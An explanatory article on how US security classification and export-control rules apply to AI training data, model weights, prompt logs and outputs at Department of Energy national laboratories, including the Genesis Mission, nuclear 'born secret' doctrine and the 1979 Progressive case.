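# Security classification and export controls on AI research data and models in national laboratories

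## National laboratories, their data and the rules that apply

The United States government uses two bodies of law, security classification and export controls, to limit who may see scientific and technical information. Classification restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Export controls limit what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and they cover much that is unclassified. Lawmakers and officials wrote most of these rules with documents, equipment and people in mind. The Department of Energy's national laboratories hold very large scientific datasets and have begun to train artificial intelligence (AI) models on them, so they now have to apply these rules to AI.

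### The 17 laboratories

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Its Office of Science, which does most of the department's basic research, oversees ten of them, all managed by contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). The department evaluates each of these contractors every year on science and operations, and the result affects the contractor's fee and its chance of a longer contract, according to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. Three more, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Other department offices oversee the remaining four.

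The Department of Energy's Office of Science laboratories are unusually open for government sites. They run most of the department's "user facilities", large instruments such as x-ray light sources, neutron sources and supercomputers that outside scientists come to use. The department's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* counts 27 such facilities and nearly 39,000 users a year. Users pay nothing, and reviewers choose among their proposals on scientific merit. Nearly half of the users do research funded by other agencies or companies. The office spent $190 million of its $8.24 billion 2025 budget on safeguards and security, a little over 2%.

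The weapons laboratories have a different mission from science laboratories such as Berkeley. According to the University of California's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab* page, Berkeley exists to create new tools for scientific discovery, and Livermore to strengthen the security of the United States. Sandia has 10,600 employees, and the National Laboratories' *Our Labs* lists nuclear weapons and defense first among its research fields. Much of the weapons laboratories' work involves Restricted Data, which is information on nuclear weapons and related matters that the Atomic Energy Act treats as classified from the start, without an official having to decide. Work with this data requires separate computers. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service for Secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services.

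Controls have to apply to particular parts of a project rather than to whole laboratories. Sandia, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, also works on bioscience, geosciences and fusion, much of which is ordinary publishable science. An open laboratory can hold a company's private data or a simulation code that may not leave the country.

### What a rule can attach to in an AI project

Genesis-Science-1, an AI model for scientific computing that the department announced in the summer of 2026, shows what those pieces are. The American company Arcee AI is leading its development, while laboratory scientists supply material, set the tasks and judge the results. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes the company's own product, but in enough detail to follow the work from start to finish.

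The project begins with raw data: instrument readings from user facilities, simulation output, and the logs that supercomputers keep of each run. People then select, clean, label and combine these into a curated dataset, which takes real work. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, told FedScoop in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that a dataset on a website is far from ready for AI. For the purposes of control, the curated dataset is also new, because combining items that were previously separate can reveal what no single item does.

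Scientists inherit code along with the data. Arcee AI mentions aging programs in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s, as a typical example. Export rules treat software as a separate item, so a simulation program can be restricted even when the physics in it appears in textbooks.

Training turns the data and code into weights, the numbers that are adjusted repeatedly to improve a model's answers. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a smaller, specialized dataset. The Department of Energy (2026) is inviting teams to fine-tune Genesis-Science-1 for particular fields. They will be able to do this because it is to be an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), Reflection AI,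 which also aims to build open-weight models, will provide models to the laboratories too.

The laboratories have good practical reasons to want open weights. Arcee AI, which has an interest in the matter, points out that a laboratory can run an open model on its own computers, keep one version unchanged for years, adapt it, and avoid depending on a company's remote service. Where the data are sensitive, running the model locally is the most important of these advantages, because scientists can use it without sending anything outside. But open release is also the only step in the project that cannot be undone, since a laboratory cannot recall weights that others have copied. The material therefore has to be checked before training, and the program accepts it only after the department's release review. Applicants who offer data pass through five gates, including one called "rights and handling".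 The public application form takes only descriptions, so applicants do not send any scientific material at that stage.

Using the model creates new data in the form of prompts and outputs. A prompt is whatever the user gives the model to work on, so a physicist who pastes in an unpublished design has put that design on whichever computer runs the model. An output may be a line of code, a number or a finding that no reviewer has seen. Genesis-Science-1 will keep a record of the prompts, code changes, datasets and conclusions from each run so that other researchers can check the work. This is good scientific practice, but the record may also contain sensitive information. The paper, which comes last, will be a technical report accompanying the weights. Arcee AI promises that people will approve decisions about publication and security.

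### The grades of data

What scientists may do with any of these pieces depends first on the grade of the information in it.

| Grade | What it is | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Information already public or cleared for release | Training, sharing and publication, within any license terms |
| Proprietary | Information that a company or other owner keeps private | Whatever the owner has agreed to |
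| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect | Work for a lawful government purpose on suitable systems; no public release while the control lasts |
| Classified | Restricted Data, and national security information that an official has decided to classify | Work by cleared people who need the information, on computers approved for that level |

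The grades partly overlap. For example, a company's trade secret can become controlled unclassified information (CUI) once an agency holds it. The grades also describe the kind of information found in documents, where a reader can point to the sensitive sentence, whereas nobody can pick out the sensitive number among the billions in a file of model weights. How reviewers decide whether a model takes on the grade of its training data depends on the classification rules.

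### Directive 189

The starting presumption that federally funded science is open dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology from universities. According to Physics Today in 1987, the government used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Scientific societies protested. Meanwhile, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, the former president of Cornell University, had studied the leak and concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it.

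National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan White House issued in 1985 as the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, covers fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security requires control, the government must use classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant or contract, and must review the work periodically afterwards. An agency may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided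 in applicable U.S. Statutes".

Physics Today wrote that the directive allowed "no shadings between open and classified research", but the magazine also correctly identified a loophole in the wording about statutes. The Atomic Energy Act and the laws behind export controls are statutes, so the controls that had disrupted conferences survived the directive.

The directive is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010. COGR, an association of research universities, reports that the department did so again in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes federal policy as generally favoring openness, with restrictions for classified research and some export-controlled information.

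CUI fits badly into this scheme because it is unclassified but still restricted, the kind of middle category the directive was supposed to rule out. The National Academies write that it "has blurred the lines". Part of the problem is legal, because the directive makes an exception only for statutes, while an agency can base a CUI category on a regulation or a government-wide policy. A defender of CUI can reply that most regulations ultimately rest on a statute. That is a fair reply for many categories, but a weaker one for a category that rests on policy alone.

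Treating research results as controlled unclassified information (CUI) can also bring a project under export controls. Lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) explain in *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* that the Commerce Department's export rules exempt fundamental research as long as the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for security or proprietary reasons. A team that agrees to treat its results as CUI may have accepted such a restriction. It can then lose the exemption and may need an export license before a foreign colleague in the same laboratory sees the work (a "deemed export").

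AI makes this more likely. A training set may combine thousands of files from many projects under many different labels, and just a few CUI files can put the release of the whole set in doubt. The directive's procedure is of limited help because an agency judges each award before the work begins, while the dataset is assembled years later from many awards that nobody had considered together.

### The Genesis Mission order

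Combining data from many projects is now national policy. On November 24, 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which the Federal Register printed as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Section 3 makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for an American Science and Security Platform, which is to bring together:

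- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI models for each scientific field, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own
- simulation and design tools, and equipment for automated experiments
- "secure access to appropriate datasets", whether proprietary, federally curated or open, along with synthetic data from the department's computers

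The Secretary had 60 days to name at least 20 scientific challenges and 90 days to identify the available computers. Within 120 days, the Secretary was to choose the first data and models and plan how to bring in datasets from other agencies, universities and approved companies. A review of robotic laboratories was due at 240 days. At 270 days, on August 21, 2026, the department was to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one of the challenges.

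Section 3 of the same order requires the Secretary to run the platform in line with classification rules, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. Under section 5, the Secretary must set up "uniform and stringent" processes for outside partners' access to data, models and computers, and must require them to comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. Anyone who wants to use the mission's resources must meet "the highest standards of vetting and authorization". But section 5 also calls for standard data-use and model-sharing agreements that make partnerships easier, and directs the president's science adviser to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally.

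These clauses create no new rule on classification or exports. They direct the Secretary to apply existing law and do not clarify it where it is unclear about models. The numbered deadlines cover computers, data, robots and a demonstration, but not the vetting of users.

Events have followed that pattern. Four months after the order, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), an expert group was still devising the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, while the department was already soliciting proposals for $293 million in awards. On July 22, 2026, the department showed the platform to a conference in a recorded video. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a single sign-on for all partner institutions, including private companies, and reports that 278 winning teams from 342 institutions will all get access. By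 October, the department counted 297 projects across 369 institutions in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The pool of prospective users was growing while officials were still working out how to vet them, though this doesn't mean that the department skipped the vetting.

The platform can combine wide sharing with strict control if it has compartments, and the Department of Energy seems to intend this. On its *Genesis Mission* website, the department promises to open "parts of" the platform to "qualified" researchers and companies, and NNSA is handling the security-focused challenges through a separate mechanism. Compartments work well for data whose classification level is already known, but less well for a project such as "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data", one of the mission's challenges, in which the department wants to digitize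 eight decades of nuclear research and make it searchable. Because the project is meant to bring scattered records together, someone has to decide what classification level the combined collection needs.

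## How AI datasets and models are classified

A derivative classifier usually decides whether a dataset or model is classified. This is a trained employee who compares a document or file with written guides. More senior officials have already decided what should be secret, under either an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act. Which one applies matters to an AI project because new information starts out unclassified under the executive order and classified under the Act.

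### National security information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, covers information about national defense and foreign relations. Such information becomes classified only when an official with "original classification authority" decides to classify it. The authority comes from the president, directly or by delegation. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the system, counted 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

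The official judges what harm an unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official records the decision in a classification guide, which lists each topic with its level, the reason for it, and a date or event that ends the classification. Derivative classifiers work from these guides or from documents that are already marked.

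Ten Department of Energy officials had original classification authority in 2022, and one of them, the Director of the Office of Classification, made almost all the decisions, according to the department's review of its guides (Department of Energy, 2022). Of the department's 128 guides, 88 contained a total of 3,374 national security topics. Its headquarters program had certified 534 derivative classifiers. Candidates take a course and an exam, then a practical test on each guide they want to use, and they may classify only in subjects they have passed. The tests consist of sentences, paragraphs and multiple-choice questions, which are good preparation for reading reports but seem unlikely to prepare anyone to judge a file of model weights. The laboratories also have help on site, such as Sandia's classification office, which assists with determinations and contributes to the department's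 guides, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started With Classified*.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy sets out its classification procedure in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), Part 1045 of its regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Director of the Office of Classification decides whether new information that fits the Act's definition stays classified.

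The Director must first make sure that nobody is using classification for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a mistake or restraining competition. The Director then applies the regulation's presumptions. Detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are presumed to be Restricted Data. Basic science, magnetic fusion and most civilian reactor technology are presumed to be unclassified. Next, the Director weighs seven criteria, including whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. Although the Act's default is secrecy, the regulation bars the Director from classifying information if significant doubt remains about the need to do so.

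The levels have the same names as under the executive order, but the test for Confidential is "undue risk to the common defense and security". Restricted Data stays classified longer because it is never declassified automatically, even after a leak.

When no guide covers the information, a derivative classifier may not decide its classification. The case goes to the agency's Restricted Data management official, who may know of other guidance, and then to the Director. The Director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers the information and 90 days to finish a new determination. Meanwhile, the laboratory must protect the material as at least Secret Restricted Data. New kinds of data are the most likely to lack a guide, so AI projects may face this delay more often than most projects.

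Under Part 1045, a derivative classifier can review material that might contain Restricted Data if it is staying inside the government, but the Director or a department official with delegated authority must review it before publication. The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) also requires public affairs staff to coordinate with the local classification officer before releasing any document in a classified subject area.

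### When unclassified facts add up

Both laws allow officials to classify a combination of facts that are individually harmless. Part 1045 distinguishes two ways in which this can happen.

Classification by association is based on the link between separate facts. The fact that a certain truck leaves a depot every Tuesday may be unclassified, and a list of what the depot ships on Tuesdays may be too, but a reader who has both can work out what is in the truck. A derivative classifier may classify a document because of such a link.

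Classification by compilation applies to large numbers of items, often similar, that become sensitive through their selection, arrangement or completeness. A derivative classifier can make this decision only if a classification guide topic covers the collection. Otherwise, the Director decides. Executive Order 13526 also has a compilation rule, which applies when a collection reveals a connection that the separate items do not.

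Classified documents often carry "portion marks", labels on each paragraph that let a reader extract the unclassified ones. Material that is Restricted Data by compilation never carries them, because no single portion is sensitive on its own. For the same reason, a team cannot make such a dataset unclassified by deleting the sensitive rows.

Checking for compilation is also much harder than checking a document. Noguchi points out in 2023 slides on engineering models that a set of linked models may count as a compilation, and that every subset a user can reach creates a new context in which to judge the facts. Nobody can check every subset, since a table of 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs alone, and the number of its possible subsets has 302 digits. A reviewer has to ask what the collection as a whole reveals, which only someone who knows the subject well is likely to suspect.

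### Datasets, weights, prompts and outputs

The nuclear rules do not mention AI models, but their definitions are broad enough to include them. The rules apply to "matter", meaning any representation of information "regardless of physical form or characteristics". Classified matter is anything, physical or electronic, that "contains or reveals" classified information.

A dataset raises no new legal question. It is classified if any item in it is, or if the compilation is.

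Model weights are harder to classify than datasets because a weights file does not contain its training text in readable form. Its classification depends on what the weights reveal, so if a user can get a classified fact out of a model by asking for it, the file is classified. This is a practical concern because researchers have extracted passages of training text from models. But there appears to be no published federal guidance that weights automatically take on the classification of their training data.

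Under some official wording, training a model on a classified report might well count as derivative classification. Department of Commerce training material describes "generating" as one kind of derivative classification, in which a person takes information from a classified source and puts it into another form or medium. Security rules for contractors in the Code of Federal Regulations likewise cover people who "generate in new form" information that is already classified. But both texts are about information that survives the change of form, and how much survives model training is disputed.

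Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a contractor's page on protecting such systems, says that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. This is a useful working rule because it is simple and spares reviewers from having to prove that a model with billions of weights reveals nothing. But it seems to overstate the law, since classification under the nuclear regulation depends on what a file contains or reveals, not where it came from. A filter trained to sort classified email into folders, for example, may reveal nothing important. Most reviewers will probably apply the inheritance rule anyway, because they would be held responsible for a mistake.

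Having a model inherit the classification of its training data is not always safe. A post on a Canisius University blog argues that a language model trained on several sources will learn relationships among them, and that nobody can guarantee those relationships won't warrant a higher classification than the sources. This is a form of compilation in which the training process combines the information and no person sees the result laid out in a table.

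Training on classified data also makes it harder to limit users to information they are cleared for and need to know. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Defense Department plans to train copies of commercial models on classified data inside accredited data centers. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees little risk of the information reaching the public. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, he worries that one model serving the whole department could give people information above their clearance. A file server can restrict access by folder, but a model doesn't store information in folders that can be restricted this way. The simplest remedy is a separate model for each group of users, which gives up some of the benefit of combining the data.

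The ordinary classification rules mostly work for prompt logs. A log that contains a classified prompt is classified. But a log is also a compilation, because a month of a physicist's unclassified questions may show what the physicist is designing. The rules on drafts fit logs badly. Under Part 1045, an unreviewed draft must carry the markings of the highest level it might contain, and a classifier must review it once the laboratory has kept it for more than 180 days after the last change. A log that grows every day never goes 180 days without a change, so a laboratory would have to close its logs at intervals, or file them permanently, to trigger the review.

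A model's outputs are new matter, and a classifier must review them if they might contain Restricted Data, even when the model was given only public text. Under the regulation, information in the open literature may still be classified, and a review is required when a person with access to Restricted Data incorporates such information into a new document. That person also may not confirm or comment on the accuracy of information in the open literature. A model might also infer classified information that appears in none of its sources, which raises a separate legal question. For ordinary work, the main problem is volume, because reviewers who could keep up with scientists' own writing may not be able to keep up with the output of their models.

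### A thousand seals

Suppose that a weapons laboratory ages 1,000 rubber seals of a type used in a weapon and records each seal's production batch, storage temperature and number of days until it leaked. A derivative classifier checks the guide and finds that the life of a single seal is unclassified, so the laboratory keeps the records on an ordinary computer. But together the records show that seals from one batch fail early within a narrow band of temperatures. This pattern reveals when certain weapons are unreliable, and under the rules such information about operational performance is presumed to be Restricted Data.

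Two years later, a machine-learning team combines the records into one table to train a model. Someone has to notice that the table might be classified. If a team member does, the team must protect it at the highest classification level that might apply while a derivative classifier looks for a guide topic on collections of seal data. The classifier finds none, so the case goes to the Director, who decides after 80 days that the table is Secret Restricted Data.

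The team moves the table to a classified computer. The laboratory must remove the copy on the team's open server, which is now spillage, meaning classified information on a system not approved for it. The 1,000 original records are still individually unclassified, but anyone who can access all of them can rebuild the table, so the laboratory would be wise to restrict access to the set.

On the classified computer, the team trains a small model that predicts how long a seal will last from its batch and temperature. The model's few hundred weights contain none of the records, but a user can request a prediction for every batch at every temperature, plot the results, and see the dip. Because the weights reveal this pattern, they are also Secret Restricted Data, and deleting the table would not change that. The team might also train a second model on the same table to catch typing errors in batch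 numbers. That model would learn what a batch number looks like and possibly nothing else. It would be Secret if weights inherit the level of their data, but it may well be unclassified if the level depends on what the model reveals.

The team then asks to publish the model that predicts leaks. The local classifier can't approve this, so the request goes to the Director or a delegate, who refuses. The team can retrain the model without the batch column, so that the bad batch is averaged with the others. A reviewer would have to query the new model across the whole range of temperatures to check that no trace of the dip remains. Part 1045 doesn't specify how thoroughly a reviewer must test a file before concluding that it reveals nothing. It does offer a compromise already used for reports, which is to put the classified part in a separate addendum. Similarly, the team could publish its method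 and code but withhold the weights.

All this depended on the team member noticing the pattern. Otherwise, the request would have described an unclassified model of aging rubber, and the release reviewer would have had to find the pattern from the weights alone.

### Notice 2026-01

The government's general guidance on AI and classified information is a short notice, *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), which the Information Security Oversight Office issued on March 30, 2026. It prohibits agency personnel from entering classified information or CUI into any AI system that is "Internet-enabled", that connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or that otherwise connects to environments without the necessary accreditation or protection. For other systems, the notice advises agencies to have their information technology, security, classification and CUI staff assess the system together,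 and to update their policies.

The ban on Internet-enabled systems has an obvious aim but is loosely worded. Read literally, it would keep controlled unclassified information (CUI) out of a government cloud service that already meets the standard for CUI. An agency lawyer could defend that reading or a narrower one, supported by the word "otherwise", in which the ban applies only if the Internet connection leads somewhere unapproved.

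The notice also has less direct force at the national laboratories than elsewhere. It covers national security information and CUI, and so leaves out Restricted Data, which the weapons laboratories most need to protect. It is addressed to "agency personnel", while most laboratory scientists work for contractors. The Atomic Energy Act and the laboratories' contracts still forbid scientists to paste a weapon design into a public chatbot, but a laboratory has to look beyond the notice for its rules.

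To help agencies discuss AI systems, the notice sorts them into types:

| Type | Main features in the notice | An example of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Takes in new data, may change its behavior, and may answer the same input differently over time | A chatbot that learns from its users |
| Closed | Stays the same until developers change it, with output that people can largely know in advance | A pre-trained model with no updates or only planned ones |
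| One-way (or "asymmetric") | Takes in outside information but passes on nothing the user provides beyond a set boundary | An assistant that reads updated reference material and keeps users' questions inside |

These definitions conflict when applied to an ordinary language model. A model whose weights never change, running on a computer with no outside connection, fits the notice's own example of a closed system, a pre-trained model without updates. But such a model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it can answer the same question differently each time and isn't closed by the test of predictable output.

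Secrecy depends on where the prompt goes, who can read it later, and whether anyone will train on it. Predictability doesn't determine any of these, since even a perfectly predictable program can send every prompt to another country. The one-way category is the most relevant to these questions, but an assistant that searches the web has to send out a query, which may be sensitive if the user's question was. Such a system is one-way only if the agency copies the outside material in beforehand.

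The ban does not use these categories, so the confusion has limited legal effect. The greater weakness is that the notice regulates what people enter into a system but does not address the status of model weights after training on classified data.

### Energy Department Policy 203.1

The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Policy 203.1, gives more practical instructions. The Secretary approved it on December 29, 2025, and the department made an administrative change on January 28, 2026. Users must make sure that every prompt, "whether independent or aggregated", respects the limits of the tool. This wording usefully covers questions that are harmless individually but together exceed those limits. A person who is unsure whether information is classified must consult a derivative classifier or another classification expert before entering it.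 If none is available, the policy names the chief AI officer or chief information security officer as a substitute, though neither position qualifies its holder as a classifier.

The same policy requires people to follow existing data markings and security controls when training or prompting a model. Access to a model, and permission to fine-tune it, must match the sensitivity of the data. If controlled information appears in an output, staff must follow the department's existing spillage procedures. Those procedures work for the output, which is a file that someone can isolate and delete, but they do not deal with the model, which may produce the same information again.

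Policy 203.1 exempts generative AI used for basic or applied research, which is most of what the laboratories do. The department says it made this exemption to avoid restricting experiments and rapid development. The policy also exempts AI that forms part of a national security system, the legal term for government computers used in intelligence, weapons or classified work. It therefore covers an administrator who uses a chatbot to summarize a contract, but not a physicist who trains a model on detector data or a weapons designer who uses a model on a classified network.

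The exemptions remove only the requirements that the policy adds. Classification law still applies to both the physicist and the designer, and designers on classified networks also work under much stricter rules. Researchers at open laboratories are the most exposed, because they may never have had classification training and the instruction to ask first does not apply to them. Part 1045 covers anyone who generates material that might contain Restricted Data, but researchers have to know enough to recognize that their material might contain it.

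### Over-classification and irreversible release

When the rules are this uncertain, the easiest choice for a reviewer is to classify. Officials have complained about overclassification for decades, but they have little data on it. The last government-wide counts are for 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because agencies' figures were so poor. If the 2017 figures are roughly right, agencies made more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so a single overcautious line in a classification guide can affect a great many later decisions.

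In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common fault was a missing list of sources, so this figure does not measure over-classification. The office also reviewed nine classification guides from the Commerce and State Departments and a defense research agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Three of the guides did not give specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader.

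None of these guides came from the Department of Energy. The department's 2022 review was much more favorable, but it was a self-assessment. Of 3,374 topics, the department recommended longer classification for 12 and shorter classification for none. It is a little odd that so thorough a review found no topic that could be declassified sooner.

Senior officials now acknowledge that classification problems can slow information sharing and innovation. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel at which its members discussed how chronic over-classification slows intelligence sharing. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures produce incorrect classifications and slow innovation "by trapping vital data in stovepipes", quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW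 Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools within 180 days. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on the rollout on November 24. The military pilot does not extend to the Energy Department's guides.

CUI has the same problem in a milder form. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, recalled that the general guidance for contractors was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI", according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

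The best evidence on how too much secrecy harms science comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed their work or filed abroad risked prison and a $10,000 fine. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war. The economist Daniel Gross used this sudden end to measure the orders' effects in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019).

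Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents with one another, according to NBER's summary of the study, *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later inventors than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). The loss of follow-on work was greater when the applicant had not been a government research contractor during the war.

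Technical words from the secret patents became sharply more common in 1945, once the orders ended, which suggests that secrecy had also kept the inventions out of public view, as the government wanted. But some of the costs continued long after the orders ended. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023), the later version of the study, found that affected firms moved their patenting away from the restricted fields, and that this shift lasted until at least 1960.

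The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the 15% figure should not be applied to AI models. Inventions from 1945 may have differed from those of 1940 in ways unrelated to secrecy, and citations measure later invention only roughly. A secrecy order also withheld the inventor's patent, whereas a classified model remains available to cleared scientists.

There is a strong argument for holding back weights trained on sensitive nuclear data. Open release, unlike delay, cannot be undone. If a reviewer has real doubts about what a model reveals, delaying its release sets back other people's research by some months. Methods for extracting information from models are also likely to improve, so a file that looks safe today may reveal more later.

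The argument for delaying release is much weaker as a general policy, because it applies to every scientific paper and because delay is not fully reversible either. The firms in Gross's study did not simply return to their old fields when the orders ended. The nuclear regulation makes delay especially easy to extend, since Restricted Data has no expiry date and the department has to review its guides only once every five years. A laboratory that withholds a model out of caution would do better to write down what it fears the weights reveal and set a date to test whether they do.

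## Nuclear secrets that a model works out for itself

A model trained only on public text can produce nuclear weapons information that the law treats as secret. It might combine facts from scattered papers, or work out a result that no paper contains. A review of the training data will not catch this, because none of the data is secret. The Atomic Energy Act still applies, because it defines Restricted Data by subject and makes no exception for people who found the information on their own. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine. The government has gone to court to enforce it against an unwilling publisher only once, in 1979, and that case ended without a final ruling.

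### Secret from the start

In the history *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist writes that the doctrine covers private people as well as officials and contractors. The Act does not forbid a private person to originate Restricted Data, but it does forbid passing it to anyone who lacks authorization. Quist points out the odd result that a person without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

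Congress adopted automatic secrecy in 1946 after failing to find a narrower rule. Senator McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Nobody could settle where basic science ended and technical information began, so the final Act controlled nearly everything about atomic energy. The 1954 Act made declassification easier but kept the automatic secrecy. AI has revived this difficulty, because the physics that makes a model useful to a reactor engineer is largely the physics a weapon designer needs.

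A wartime example shows why Congress thought secrecy was worthwhile. In 1940, American physicists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist notes that the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American figure. But the secrecy worked only because the Germans had to do the measurement themselves and made a mistake. A model that could spot such a mistake would remove that protection, even if it had never seen the withheld paper.

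The Energy Department's rules are milder than the doctrine. Under Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register but need not reveal any details.

This procedure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information was already secret. On a strict reading of the Act, the information was secret all along and the Secretary merely recognizes this, but the plain meaning of the regulation is that private information becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary signs. The difference matters a great deal to an AI company because, if the strict reading is right, its model could have been revealing secrets for months before any official noticed.

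The regulation also seems to treat laboratories and companies differently. If a model at Livermore and a model at a private company produced the same new result, only Livermore would clearly have to secure it while officials decided whether it was classified.

Secretaries have seldom used the power over private work. The first decision under the current procedure came on June 26, 2001, and covered parts of SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium with lasers. Officials had classified private work before then. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, initially called SILEX unique but printed a correction after the head of the classification office told it of at least one other case, involving a similar laser technology. A former head recalled that some laser fusion work by the company KMS Fusion was considered classified in the early 1970s. In 1972, the Atomic Energy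 Commission, the department's predecessor, told "any person" working on isotope separation to report each process once it had been demonstrated.

More often, officials asked and people complied. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. According to Quist, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. Since nobody sued, no judge had to decide whether the government could have forced them to comply.

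### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. On February 27, 1979, the magazine delivered a copy to the department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. Reviewers concluded that a significant part of it was Secret Restricted Data. Officials offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine declined, and the government sued on March 8.

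The government's theory was new to most press lawyers. In *‘Born Classified’*, a newspaper column written while the case was under way, Goodale (1979) explained that the government had to show only that Morland's information met the Act's definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires. It did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. He accepted that some of the material was already public, but found that Morland's article contained important concepts that were not, and that it was more accurate and complete than anything in the open literature. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognizing which facts mattered, asking the right questions and making good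 guesses. He compared this to how the physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

Warren worried that a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think the article was a recipe, and he wrote that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement. Building one takes a large industry and many scientists.

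The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance, which lawyers call a "prior restraint". In 1971 the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had been involved. He seems to have decided the matter by comparing the two mistakes he could make. A later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly allowing publication could result in nuclear war.

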